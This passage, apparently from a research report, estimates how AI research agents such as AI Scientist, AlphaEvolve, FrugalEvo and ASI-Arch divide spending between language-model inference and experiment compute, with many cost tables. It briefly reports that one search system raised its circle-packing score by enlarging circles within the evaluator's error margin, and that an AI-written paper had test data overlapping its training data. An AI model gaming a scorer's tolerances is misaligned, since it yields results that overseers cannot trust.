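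Each point in the tree, or node, consists of an experiment limited to one hour and the language-model calls that support it. Claude Sonnet 4 plans the experiment and writes the code. If the program runs, the system plots the results and GPT-4o checks the plots for faults, while OpenAI's o3 criticises the code. GPT-4o also helps choose which nodes to develop further. A quick experiment can therefore need several calls to three different models, which raises inference's share of the cost. Replication nodes lower that share because they use more experiment compute but need little new inference. They repeat an experiment with different random numbers to measure how much the result varies. Aggregation nodes then combine the results without running another experiment.

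Fixing a flawed plot can also use experiment compute. If GPT-4o finds a misleading plot or a missing legend, the system marks the whole node as faulty, even though the experiment ran correctly. To correct the node, Sonnet writes a new version of the experiment, which the system then runs. In the first AI Scientist, plotting came after the experiments, so a bad plot did not require another training run.

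A complete run takes from several hours to more than 15. Reserving one H100 for 15 hours costs $30, compared with $5 to $10 of GPU time per paper in the original Sonnet runs. For inference to remain 57% of the total, the API bill for such a run would have to be $39. The system develops several nodes at once, so a run might need more than one GPU, and each extra H100 would add $30. But the GPUs are idle while the system writes and reviews, which takes up much of a run, so the run time alone doesn't establish how the cost divides between inference and experiments.

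The cost of one run is also a poor guide to the cost of a good paper. Yamada and colleagues selected the best output at each stage by hand before submitting three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They report how much the system produced during this process.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared with the next paper) | 8 | 24 |
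| Label noise | 25 (shared with the previous paper) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

One of the three papers, on a way of training networks to combine simple operations, scored high enough for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as planned, because an AI system had written it. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. A check of the withdrawn paper's code found that about 57% of its test data also appeared in its training data.

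If each of the 30 experimental attempts reserved one H100 for ten hours, which is within the reported range, the successful paper's own run would cost $20 in GPU time and all 30 would cost $600. That is $200 for each of the three submissions, only one of which was accepted. Token costs also grew, partly because the successful paper was the best of 24 write-ups, and redrafting the same results uses more tokens but no further training.

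Human selection kept these costs down. Yamada and colleagues point out that without it the system would have produced the same papers, but among many others and at a higher total cost. On the same assumptions, one attempt at each of the 161 ideas would have cost $3,220 in GPU time, over five times as much as the 30 attempts. The GPU and API bills also exclude the work of the people who read the ideas, checked the code and chose between drafts. The team found that larger searches, which use more compute, can produce better papers.

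### Revising papers instead of writing them

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives both a dollar cost and GPU-hours for a system that revises papers. The system starts with a paper that reviewers have criticised, along with its code, and has to keep the main idea. Over five rounds, one agent runs new experiments, adds comparisons and edits the text. Another agent, with no memory of earlier versions, reviews the result and provides the criticisms for the next round.

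Five rounds cost about $65 and take nine hours on one Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory. Vats and colleagues attribute most of the expense to API charges for the research agent, and less to reviewing. They do not make clear whether the $65 includes the GPU, but they report dollars and GPU time separately in their total for 30 papers (roughly $2,000 and 270 GPU-hours), which suggests that it does not.

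Inference accounts for most of the cost whether or not the $65 includes GPU time. At the standard rate, nine GPU-hours cost $18, so inference's share is 72% if the $65 includes them and 78% if it doesn't. The standard rate is for an H100, and AppliedScientist used a different card. At $1 an hour, the share would be 86% to 88%. A Sonnet run of the first AI Scientist spent about $5 on tokens and used 1.9 GPU-hours per idea. AppliedScientist spends about 13 times as much on API charges per paper and uses about five times as many GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the GPUs and tasks differ, but inference spending grew by a larger factor than GPU time.

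The choice of papers keeps experiments cheap here as well. Vats and colleagues included only papers with public code that could run on a CPU or a single 96 GB GPU, which ruled out any paper whose main result required a large training run. The share above 70% therefore applies to revising small-scale research. The reviewer's instructions also favor specific comparisons over large experiments that would take too long.

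The $2,000 also covers less than the whole study, since it matches one pass through the 30 papers at $65 each. Vats and colleagues compared three sources of guidance: human reviews followed by AI reviews, AI reviews throughout, and a fixed instruction for the system to criticise its own work. If they ran all three on every paper, the study would have cost about $6,000 and used 810 GPU-hours.

The system fixed problems of execution much more often than weak ideas. In the runs that began with human reviews, it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in areas such as evidence, comparisons and writing, but only two of 18 that concerned novelty or importance. One pass over the 30 papers cost about $15 per weakness resolved. The average score from the system's own reviewer rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. The average from an outside automated reviewer rose less,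 from 5.50 to 6.15.

Some of the later rounds may have been unnecessary. Vats and colleagues give the score after every round for ten randomly selected papers. All ten had reached their best revised score by the fourth round, and three had reached it by the second. Stopping each paper once it reached that score would have taken 2.9 rounds on average and cost about $38 instead of $65, if every round costs the same. But a system can't identify the best round without running the later ones, and the scores fluctuate enough that some of the peaks may be due to chance. Later rounds may also cost more than earlier ones, because the research agent draws on all its previous drafts, reviews and results.

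## What do evolutionary code-search agents spend?

The share of cost that goes to researcher inference varies too widely across evolutionary code searches for any figure to be typical. By the estimates below, it is about 10% for a search that trained each selected network for 21 hours, and would be about 90% for a search for geometric packings that runs each candidate for a minute. Generating a candidate costs less than a cent in both cases, and the difference comes mainly from how long each candidate takes to score.

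### What one turn of the loop costs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) divides each iteration of the loop into five steps: sampling earlier programs, building a prompt from them, generating edits, evaluating the new candidate and storing it with its scores. The prompt can also include background material, even whole research papers.

Almost all the cost arises in generation and evaluation. Sampling, assembling the prompt and storing the result take very little computing, although the length of the prompt determines how many input tokens the model has to read. If a search produces *N* candidates, and each costs *g* dollars to generate and *e* dollars to evaluate, then

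total cost = *N* × (*g* + *e*)

*N* cancels out of the inference share, so running the same search for longer changes the share only if the prompts or the evaluations grow.

Many systems generate more candidates than they fully evaluate, and then the two costs need separate counts:

total cost = (candidates generated × *g*) + (candidates evaluated × *e*)

AlphaEvolve can test candidates in stages of increasing difficulty and drop those that do badly early on. Suppose the first test takes one minute, and one candidate in ten goes on to a second test that takes an hour. The average evaluation then takes seven minutes, instead of the 61 it would take to run both tests on every candidate. The cost of generating each candidate stays the same, so inference makes up a larger share of the total cost.

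Some users also have a language model grade candidates for qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity. Those calls count as experiment compute, although they appear on the same API bill as the calls that generate candidates.

### From millions of candidates to thousands

Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used the same kind of loop. The table lists the differences that affect cost.

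| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Evaluation of each | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Can take hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the best available |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Long context with feedback |
| Code under revision | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |

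AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates than FunSearch, so it can use much more compute to evaluate each one. Novikov and colleagues write that evaluating a new solution can take on the order of 100 compute-hours, which is 300 times FunSearch's limit.

The total evaluation time changes much less. A million FunSearch candidates that each used the full 20 minutes would take about 333,000 CPU-hours, while a thousand AlphaEvolve candidates at 100 hours each would take 100,000 compute-hours. But the price per hour may be very different. Renting one processor core costs about 5 cents an hour (an assumed round figure, used for all CPU time below), so the FunSearch total would cost about $17,000. If AlphaEvolve's compute-hours were H100-hours at the standard rate of $2, they would cost $200,000. Both totals are upper limits, and typical searches may use far less.

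These figures are not enough to work out what share of AlphaEvolve's cost went to inference. They don't include token counts, dollar costs, or the type of chip used for the 100 compute-hours. The system used two language models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, but its description does not give the proportion of calls to each.

At the upper end, however, evaluation must account for nearly all the cost. One hundred H100-hours cost $200, which would buy about 17 million output tokens at $12 per million, a September 2026 price for a mid-priced OpenAI model. Even 100 hours on a single CPU core cost $5, enough for about 400,000 tokens, and edits to a file of a few hundred lines need only a small fraction of those tokens.

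For many mathematical problems, evaluation is simple. To score a program that builds large graphs with a given property, the evaluator runs the program, checks that the property holds and counts the points in the graph. If this takes a few seconds, inference makes up almost the whole cost. Depending on the problem, the same system can spend almost everything on inference or almost everything on evaluation.

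### When does evaluation overtake generation?

Evaluation costs as much as generation when

evaluation hours = token cost per candidate ÷ price per hour

At the standard rate, a dollar buys 30 minutes on an H100. A candidate that takes 10 cents' worth of tokens to generate therefore costs as much to run as to generate if it uses three minutes of GPU time.

*FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists token prices from September 2026 for two pairs of models, each with one expensive model and one cheap one. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical candidate for which the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 3,000, with no caching.

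| Model | Token cost per candidate | Break-even on one H100 at $2 an hour | Break-even on one CPU core at $0.05 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.6 cents | 101 seconds | 67 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.2 cents | 40 seconds | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.56 cents | 10 seconds | 7 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.15 cents | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |

When an agent makes one short language-model call per candidate, almost any evaluation that trains a network on a GPU will cost more than the tokens. An evaluation on a CPU can run for minutes, and in some cases for over an hour, before it costs more than the tokens.

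Longer reasoning raises the break-even time, at which an experiment costs as much as the inference behind it. If GPT-5.6 Terra wrote another 20,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the candidate would cost about 30 cents and break even at nine minutes on an H100. The break-even time is longer still for agents that make many calls per experiment. AlphaLab, for example, spends $3 on tokens per experiment, which would pay for 90 minutes on an H100.

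### Searches with cheap evaluations

Chen and colleagues argue that language-model inference is often the largest cost of evolutionary search on computational optimisation problems. Their system, FrugalEvo, is designed to get better results from a fixed API budget by dividing the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. The expensive model analyses the problem and then proposes several strategies in a single call. The cheap model writes a trial version of each strategy, and the system ranks the strategies by score. Starting with the highest-ranked strategy, the cheap model keeps revising the program for as long as the score improves.

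FrugalEvo also orders its prompts to make better use of caching. Text that never changes comes first, then text that changes occasionally, then feedback from the latest attempt. Providers can reuse stored work only when the start of a prompt matches that of an earlier one, so this order makes more of the prompt eligible for the caching discount.

One task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. FrugalEvo spent $1.68 to reach its best result with the GPT models, 2.635996, and $0.55 to reach 2.635990 with the GLM models. Chen and colleagues give an average cost of about $50 for two systems that use teams of coding agents, CORAL and SwarmResearch, which reached 2.635985 and 2.635996. These two systems thus spent 30 to 90 times as much on API calls as FrugalEvo for nearly the same result.

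That comparison is somewhat too favorable to FrugalEvo. The two low figures cover only the spending up to the best result in the best of three runs. Each run had a budget of $2 for the GPT models or $1 for the GLM models, so getting the best of three would require budgeting $6 or $3. The last digits of the scores also mean little, because part of FrugalEvo's gain on this task came from enlarging the circles slightly within the evaluator's margin for error.

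The division of labour did help at a fixed budget. On circle packing, the pair averaged 2.6360, compared with 2.6323 when GPT-5.6 Terra did both jobs alone and 2.6346 when the cheaper Luna did. The differences were larger on a signal-processing task, where the pair averaged 0.778, Terra alone 0.685 and Luna alone 0.749. Chen and colleagues suggest that Terra alone did worst because writing the code used up money that could have paid for more exploration.

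They do not report what the evaluations cost, so their claim about inference needs a separate check. If one Terra call serves 20 candidates and each candidate needs one Luna call, with the token counts in the table above, each candidate costs 0.84 cents to generate and a $2 budget pays for about 240. If each candidate runs for one minute on one core, evaluating all of them costs about 20 cents, and inference makes up 91% of the total. At ten minutes per candidate, evaluation costs as much as inference.

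The claim is therefore plausible for small mathematical problems, but FrugalEvo's savings make it less certain. A search that used Terra for every candidate would break even at 67 minutes of CPU time, while one that split the work between the two GLM models would break even at only about three minutes. Some of the programs in these searches run optimisation routines from many starting points, which could easily take that long. Chen and colleagues measure efficiency by how quickly the score rises with API spending. This ignores the cost of evaluation, so a method could look cheaper simply by producing programs that take longer to run.

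### When candidates have to play games

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve with Gemini 3.5 Flash to improve tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. Some candidates were general search procedures meant to work in any game, and others were rules of thumb for one game, such as a way to estimate who is winning. The training set had 50 games.

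An evaluation took less than 50 milliseconds in simple games such as noughts and crosses, one to five seconds in games such as Othello, and 15 to 60 minutes in demanding games such as Shogi and Go on a 13-by-13 board. Each candidate ran on four search threads. With one core per thread, a 15-minute evaluation costs 5 cents and a 60-minute evaluation costs 20 cents. An evaluation in noughts and crosses costs almost nothing, so nearly all the money spent on a candidate for that game goes to inference. For Shogi, evaluation costs more than inference unless the candidate's tokens cost at least 5 to 20 cents.

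The average processor time per evaluation in such a search depends almost entirely on how often candidates play the slowest games. Li and colleagues name four games in the slowest group. If those four took 30 minutes each and the other 46 took five seconds each, the four would use 97% of the processor time in one pass through the training set.

Li and colleagues designed much of the system around this problem. A candidate search procedure must first do no worse than a standard algorithm on 13 varied games. It can then become a parent once it has results for enough of a random sample of games, including at least one from each of six groups. Waiting for every candidate to finish all 50 games would have cut the number of evolutionary steps by up to 95%, and counting only the first results to arrive would have favoured candidates that do well at trivial games.

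The system also stops requesting new search procedures from Gemini when five are waiting for enough results. Evaluation therefore limits the speed of this part of the search, and cheaper or faster inference alone would not speed it up. This does not prove that evaluation costs more than inference, because an API charges nothing while the system waits.

The simple formula for total cost also needs adjusting here, because one set of games can provide evidence about two candidates. The system tests a new rule of thumb by playing it with a search procedure from the archive, with a standard search algorithm, and with no search at all. The games with the archived procedure also count toward that procedure's score. New procedures get most of their results this way, so counting a separate evaluation for each candidate would count some of the compute twice.

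### When evaluation means training a network

Evaluation is much more expensive when each candidate must be trained. In *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for new designs for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Their system, OpenArchEvo, has Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the code for a network's building blocks. It trained 151 new designs for about 21 hours each on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre GPU, for an estimated total of 3,171 GPU-hours. The API bill was about $170.

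Inference and training would cost the same only if a V100 cost about 5 cents an hour. At an assumed $0.50 an hour, training costs $1,586 and inference makes up 10% of the total. At the standard H100 rate of $2 an hour, which is too high for a V100, inference would make up 3%.

Even 10% is high for evaluations this long, because most of the programs Gemini wrote were never trained. OpenArchEvo rejected about half of all proposals because they failed to run, broke a rule or nearly duplicated an earlier design. It accepted 1,080 programs in each of ten rounds, which implies about 22,000 proposals in total, at less than 0.8 cents each. A statistical model predicted how well each accepted design would perform, using 21 measurements that need no training. The system trained at most 16 designs per round, chosen for predicted performance and novelty.

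The search made about 146 proposals for every design it trained, at a token cost of $1.13 per trained design. If it had trained all 10,800 accepted programs, the GPU bill at $0.50 an hour would have been over $113,000, and inference's share of the total cost would have fallen to 0.15%. Zhao and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly for its low price and speed, because differences in the cost of a call add up over so many proposals.

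The choice of training tasks also had a large effect on cost. Each design trained on two: predicting text from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, which took about one GPU-hour, and evaluating nested lists of operations, which took about 20. With the text task alone, training 151 designs would have cost about $76, and inference would have made up 69% of the total. But the rankings on the two tasks had almost no correlation in an earlier set of 97 spiking networks, so the text task could not have replaced the list task.

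Zhao and colleagues also adapted ASI-Arch, an earlier system for designing networks, to the same problem. It uses nine agents and notes from about 100 research papers, and needs about 25,000 prompt tokens for each working program, compared with 1,200 for OpenArchEvo. The run cost about $440 in API charges and trained 39 designs. If each design took the same 21 hours to train, training cost $410 and inference made up 52% of the total. ASI-Arch's best design scored 0.653 on the combined measure, lower than OpenArchEvo's 0.872. This is weak evidence about the value of the extra tokens, because each system ran only once and OpenArchEvo trained nearly four times as many designs.

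Evaluation that involves training need not cost more than inference if the networks are small enough. In *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites a program that generates artificial training data. To score a program, the system trains a small network (0.69 million parameters) on the program's data, then trains it further on real text or puzzles and measures its performance. A search with ten candidates takes 0.71 GPU-hours on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, or about four minutes per candidate.

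At an assumed $0.50 an hour for the A6000, those four minutes cost 3.6 cents. Sonnet returns a complete program each time instead of a short edit. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of a later Sonnet model, writing about 2,400 tokens would cost as much as the GPU time. If the program is 5,000 tokens long and the prompt 7,000, the call costs about 10 cents, and inference is 73% of the total. Both lengths are assumptions, so this share is much less certain than OpenArchEvo's.

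PRECOCIAL saves GPU time by keeping one network for the whole search. Each new candidate continues training from the last accepted version of the network, and if the candidate fails, the system restores that version. Gu and colleagues compared this with versions of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve that trained a new network for every candidate. Those versions took 0.88 and 0.85 GPU-hours for ten candidates, with about the same language-model bill. PRECOCIAL did 60% fewer training steps on artificial data but saved only 17–20% of the GPU time, because most of that time went to later training on real data, which was the same for all three methods. The saving raises inference's estimated share of the cost only slightly, from 69% for the AlphaEvolve version to 73% for PRECOCIAL.

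The table compares the three searches, with both kinds of GPU at $0.50 an hour.

| Search | Designs or programs scored | Token cost of each | GPU time for each | GPU cost of each | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenArchEvo | 151 | $1.13 | 21 V100-hours | $10.50 | 10% |
| Adapted ASI-Arch | 39 | $11.28 | 21 V100-hours (assumed) | $10.50 | 52% |
| PRECOCIAL | 10 | $0.10 (estimated) | 4.3 A6000-minutes | $0.04 | 73% |

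The GPU price affects the shares but not their order. They would be 18%, 68% and 84% at $0.25 an hour, and 5%, 35% and 57% at $1 an hour.

### Training outside the search

GPU totals for a search can leave out much of the training the research required. OpenArchEvo's 3,171 hours cover only the 151 new designs. Before the search, Zhao and colleagues had trained 117 other spiking networks on the same two tasks. Twenty of them served as the starting population, and the rest helped calibrate the measurements used to compare designs. If each took 21 hours, they used another 2,457 GPU-hours. Including those hours would lower the inference share from 10% to 6%. That figure still excludes the full-scale training of the three designs selected at the end.

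PRECOCIAL's 0.71 GPU-hours also cover only the search. To compare the resulting programs fairly, Gu and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, with nine runs on each of four text and code datasets. Judging from the published search times, each run takes roughly 0.16 GPU-hours, so all 36 would take about 5.6, compared with about 8.5 for the 12 searches. Claude doesn't have to write any new programs for these final tests, so including them would reduce inference's estimated share of the cost from 73% to about 62%.

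## What do agents that run long series of training experiments spend?

When every experiment is a real training run, GPU time usually costs more than the language model that plans the work, although published accounts seldom report both costs. In the estimates below, inference made up 6–16% of the cost of a small reproduction of Karpathy's autoresearch, and probably about a tenth or less of the cost of a ten-week study that used 2,400 GPU-hours. For two larger searches, the estimates range widely, from about 5% to about half, because their token costs have to be guessed.

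### Five-minute runs

Each autoresearch experiment trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU and measures how well it predicts unseen text. In *Low-Cost Autoresearch with HPC-AI.COM*, Lei puts the cost of a reproduction at less than $2, with about $1.60 spent on 1.5 hours of H200 time and about $0.30 on API calls. Inference was therefore about 16% of the cost.

HPC-AI.com sells both the GPU time and the API access, and the article is an advertisement for them. Its figures are also inconsistent. An hour and a half fits 18 five-minute rounds, but the hardware entry lists 20 to 25, and the results describe 28 attempts over two hours. If all 28 ran for the full five minutes, they took 2.3 hours. The rental price of $1.07 an hour is also low for a chip newer than the H100. For 2.3 hours at the standard rate of $2 an hour, the GPU would cost $4.67 and inference's share would fall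 to 6%.

The API bill comes to just over a cent per attempt. A single GLM-5.3 call that read 10,000 tokens and wrote 3,000 would cost twice that, so either the agent read very little in each round or the token prices were very low. The reproduction used open-weight models through the company's own API. With a model ten times as expensive, the tokens would cost as much as 1.5 hours at the standard rate, and inference would make up half of the total. Inference's low share therefore depends on the choice of model as well as on the experiments.

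Seven of the 28 attempts improved the model, at a cost of about 27 cents each. The agent mostly adjusted the learning rate and tried different attention patterns, and the error measure fell from 0.994 to 0.990.

### The ten-week architecture study

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* documents a much longer series of experiments more fully. One agent tested about a hundred changes to an image-recognition network, starting with small datasets and finishing with ImageNet. The researchers did not log tokens but estimate that the agent used tens of millions in total.

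The table uses a range of prices for both the tokens and the 2,400 GPU-hours. Because the cluster mixed older and newer chips, a GPU-hour is priced at either $2 or $0.50, the rate assumed earlier for older cards. Tokens are priced at the Opus rates of $5 per million for input and $25 per million for output, with cached input at a tenth of the full input price. Output is assumed to make up 5% of the tokens.

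| Tokens used | Caching | Token cost | Share with GPUs at $2 | Share with GPUs at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | All input | $17 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 50 million | All input | $86 | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 50 million | None | $300 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 100 million | None | $600 | 11% | 33% |

Inference reaches its highest share of the total only with the most tokens, no caching and the cheapest GPUs. AlphaLab provides a rough check on the token cost. It spent $5.41 per experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which would be about $540 for a hundred experiments. That is near the top of the table's range and would make inference 10% of the total at the standard rate.

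Elapsed time is less useful for estimating the token bill. About 90% of the ten weeks went to queueing or training, and the paper attributes the remaining 10% to agent activity. That 10% is 168 hours, or more than an hour and a half for each change tested. Yet the paper says that in a typical cycle the agent edits the code in under a minute and takes seconds to submit the job and interpret the result. The agent may have spent far less than 168 hours generating text, or typical cycles may have been much slower than described, and these two explanations imply very different token bills.

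Most of the agent's waiting was for training to finish. The agent ran one job at a time on at most two GPUs, so 2,400 GPU-hours required at least 1,200 hours of training, or 71% of the ten weeks. Queueing took at most about 19% of the ten weeks and used no tokens or GPU-hours.

Human supervision may have cost more than the compute. The researchers spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during active phases. If every day of the ten weeks was active, they spent 70 to 140 hours, which would cost $7,000 to $14,000 at $100 an hour. The GPUs cost $4,800 at the standard rate.

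For comparison, *MatHarness*, the materials-science system, used 970 GPU-hours for simulations, which would cost $1,940 at the standard rate. Its estimated API bill is at most a few tens of dollars, so inference would be less than 5% of the total. If its 13,679 tool calls cost just one cent each, they would add up to $137 and raise that share to 7%.

### Thousands of small models

ASI-Arch, the system that Zhao and colleagues later adapted for spiking networks, originally searched for better forms of linear attention. Attention lets a language model relate each word to earlier ones. The computation it requires normally grows with the square of the text's length, but in linear attention it grows in proportion to the length. Xu, Liu and colleagues report 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours for this search in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025).

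The system first trained every candidate at 20 million parameters on a billion tokens, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per experiment. It then trained about 150 of the 1,350 successful candidates at 340 million parameters, and five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens each. The best finalist scored 0.97 points above the baseline in average accuracy, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed model in the comparison.

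Those five finalists may account for about a quarter of all the GPU time. In speed tests they trained at 3,400 to 4,200 tokens a second. If those speeds are for one GPU, each finalist took 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours to train, and all five took about 5,300 in total. The language models had already designed them, so this training needed little further inference.

Neither the account of the search nor the description of its set-up gives a token count or an API bill. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, proposed and coded each design, checked that it was new and free of obvious errors, repaired failed runs and analysed the results. Zhao and colleagues' adapted version spent $11.28 on tokens for each design it trained. By coincidence, 5.6 GPU-hours at the standard rate cost the same, so if the original spent that much on tokens per design, inference would account for 50% of the cost of the first stage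 and 33% of the cost of the whole project. At a tenth of that token cost, the shares would be 9% and 5%. The adapted version trained only 39 designs, for a different kind of network, so its figure is a weak guide to the original's token cost.

Failed proposals are one reason an experiment could use many tokens. In a later test with the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid result, so each valid result took 2.7 attempts on average. OpenEvolve, a general-purpose code-search system, succeeded in 8% of attempts and needed about 12 per valid result. An attempt that fails the checks before training uses tokens but no GPU time. An attempt that fails during training uses both, but an automatic monitor limits the GPU time by stopping runs that are more than twice as slow as the baseline or whose loss is suspiciously low.

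The API bill would also include some experiment compute, because a language-model judge provides one third of each candidate's score, based on qualities such as novelty and elegance. Those calls are part of the evaluation, so counting the whole bill as researcher inference would slightly overstate the inference share.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026), a system that also designs linear attention, describes each architecture evaluation as costing hours of GPU training, much like ASI-Arch's average.

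### Fewer and larger experiments

A more recent search on the same problem trained far fewer candidates and spent more on each. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra for 16 AI researchers, each with a different scientific background. Over 80 iterations, these agents trained and evaluated 63 designs with about 150 million parameters each.

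Every design received the same budget of about 1.56 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on fewer tokens. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but training runs reach only part of that. At 40% of the peak, training one design takes 11 GPU-hours, and at 10% it takes 43. All 63 designs would need about 680 to 2,700 GPU-hours, or $1,360 to $5,450 at the standard rate.

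Each iteration also involves a lot of language-model work. One researcher agent reads its own history and the team's results, then writes a proposal. A reviewer checks the mathematics, and if the proposal passes, another reviewer judges whether it is worth testing. The researcher revises it, a separate agent writes the code, and the researcher reflects on the outcome. At an assumed $20 per iteration, the 80 iterations would cost $1,600, and inference would make up 23–54% of the search's total cost. The assumed figure is well above AlphaLab's $5.41 to allow for the extra reviews and revisions.

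Testing the winning design at a larger scale used more compute than the search. Liu and colleagues trained it and three existing designs at about 1.3 billion parameters. Each run used about 46 times as much compute as a search candidate, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Together the four runs used as much compute as 185 candidates, nearly three times the 63 in the search. If these runs used the GPUs as efficiently as the search did, including them would reduce inference's estimated share from 23–54% to 7–23%.

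The other comparisons in the study would have affected the split between inference and experiment costs much less. To test whether the team's organisation mattered, Liu and colleagues ran further searches without the scientific backgrounds or private memories, or with a fixed order of researchers. Those searches needed both new proposals and new training runs, so they added to both costs.

### Why longer runs lower the inference share

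An agent needs the same number of tokens to choose an experiment, write its code and interpret the outcome, however long the training run lasts. Once GPU time is most of the cost, doubling the length of the run nearly halves inference's share of the total. The table shows this for one GPU at the standard rate.

| Length of run | 1 cent of tokens | 30 cents of tokens | $3 of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
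| 5 minutes | 6% | 64% | 95% |
| 2.5 hours | 0.2% | 6% | 38% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 6 days | below 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The share of a system's cost that goes to tokens depends on both the length of its training runs and how much it spends on tokens per experiment. The autoresearch reproduction had the shortest training runs in this section, but tokens were only 6% of its cost because it spent about a cent on them per attempt. An agent that spent $3 on tokens per experiment would need a training run of more than 23 hours to reach the same share.

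The effect of run length is easier to isolate within one campaign. The ten-week study had about 130 substantive runs, with a median length of 2.5 hours. If each had taken the median time on one GPU, they would have used 325 GPU-hours, or $650 at the standard rate. With $300 of tokens, inference would have been 32% of the total instead of 6%. Most of the difference comes from a few long ImageNet runs, the longest of which took about six days. If that run used two GPUs, as jobs in the ImageNet phase did, it took 288 GPU-hours, or 12% of the campaign's total.

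*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which agents read a great deal and run very short jobs. The agents reproduce published AI papers at reduced scale and turn them into tasks for other agents. For 1,000 papers, they used 51 billion input tokens, 231 million output tokens, 2,286 GPU-hours and 28,338 CPU-hours. They submitted about 240,000 jobs, using an average of 34 seconds of GPU time and 213,000 input tokens per job.

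At the standard rate for GPUs and 5 cents per CPU-hour, the hardware cost about $6,000. At Opus prices, the tokens would cost about $31,000 if all the input came from the cache and $261,000 if none did, so inference would make up 84% to 98% of the total. The actual bill was probably lower, because the agents alternated between GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models. But the tokens would cost less than the hardware only if their average price were under 12 cents per million, which is less than a quarter of the cached input price for Opus.

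The effect of run length also depends on the agent making few calls while it waits. The agent in the ten-week study did not do this reliably at first. During the first phase, the researchers changed its instructions so that it ended its turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking the scheduler, and a small script woke it when the job finished.

Some systems call the agent at intervals during long jobs. Lu, Konan and Liu's system can show the agent the latest logs at regular intervals so that it can cancel a run with a broken data path or a diverging loss. If each review reads 50,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000, it costs about 5 cents at Opus prices. With hourly reviews on one GPU, inference's share of the total cost would level off at about 2.4%, however long the run lasted. Stopping a faulty run early also raises that share, because it reduces GPU spending.

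Long waits can add a further cost if the provider discards the cached history before the agent resumes. Rereading 200,000 tokens would then cost $1 at the full Opus price instead of 10 cents at the cached price. This happens once per wait, so it adds much less per hour of training to a six-day run than to a two-hour one.

Designers also have a reason to use more tokens on planning when each run is expensive. Liu and colleagues use two reviewers, and Xu and colleagues check for novelty and errors, to stop poor experiments before they reach the GPUs. In Liu and colleagues' search, 17 of the 80 iterations ended without a completed evaluation. Longer runs lower inference's share of the total cost. Extra planning partly offsets this, but would cancel it only if token spending grew as fast as GPU time.

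## Would these systems do better with a different split?

The published splits show only what each system spent, so we can't tell from them whether a different split would have worked better. Several comparisons that vary the budget, the language model or the search method come closer to an answer, but none keeps the total cost fixed while moving money between inference and experiments. They suggest that some current agents would gain little from more tokens or GPU time, because they make poor use of what they already have.

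### Average spending and marginal returns

The inference share describes average spending, but whether a split is good depends on marginal returns, the extra improvement that one more dollar would buy if spent on inference or on experiments. Two agents could each spend $80 on tokens and $20 on GPU time to raise a model's accuracy, yet differ in how much they would gain from another dollar of either.

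| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference share | 80% | 80% |
| Gain from another $10 of tokens | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Gain from another $10 of GPU time | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Effect of moving $10 from tokens to GPUs | about +0.4 points | about zero |

Agents A and B spend the same share of their budgets on inference, but agent A should move some money from tokens to experiments, while agent B would gain nothing from a small change in either direction. Each extra $10 usually buys less than the one before, so agent A would gain less from moving a second $10 than from moving the first. It should stop once an extra $10 would help as much on tokens as on experiments.

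Prices can also change the average split of spending without changing the value of the next experiment. Switching from Sonnet to DeepSeek cut inference's share of the first AI Scientist's costs from 57% to 5%, but the templates were the same.

### Limits chosen by designers

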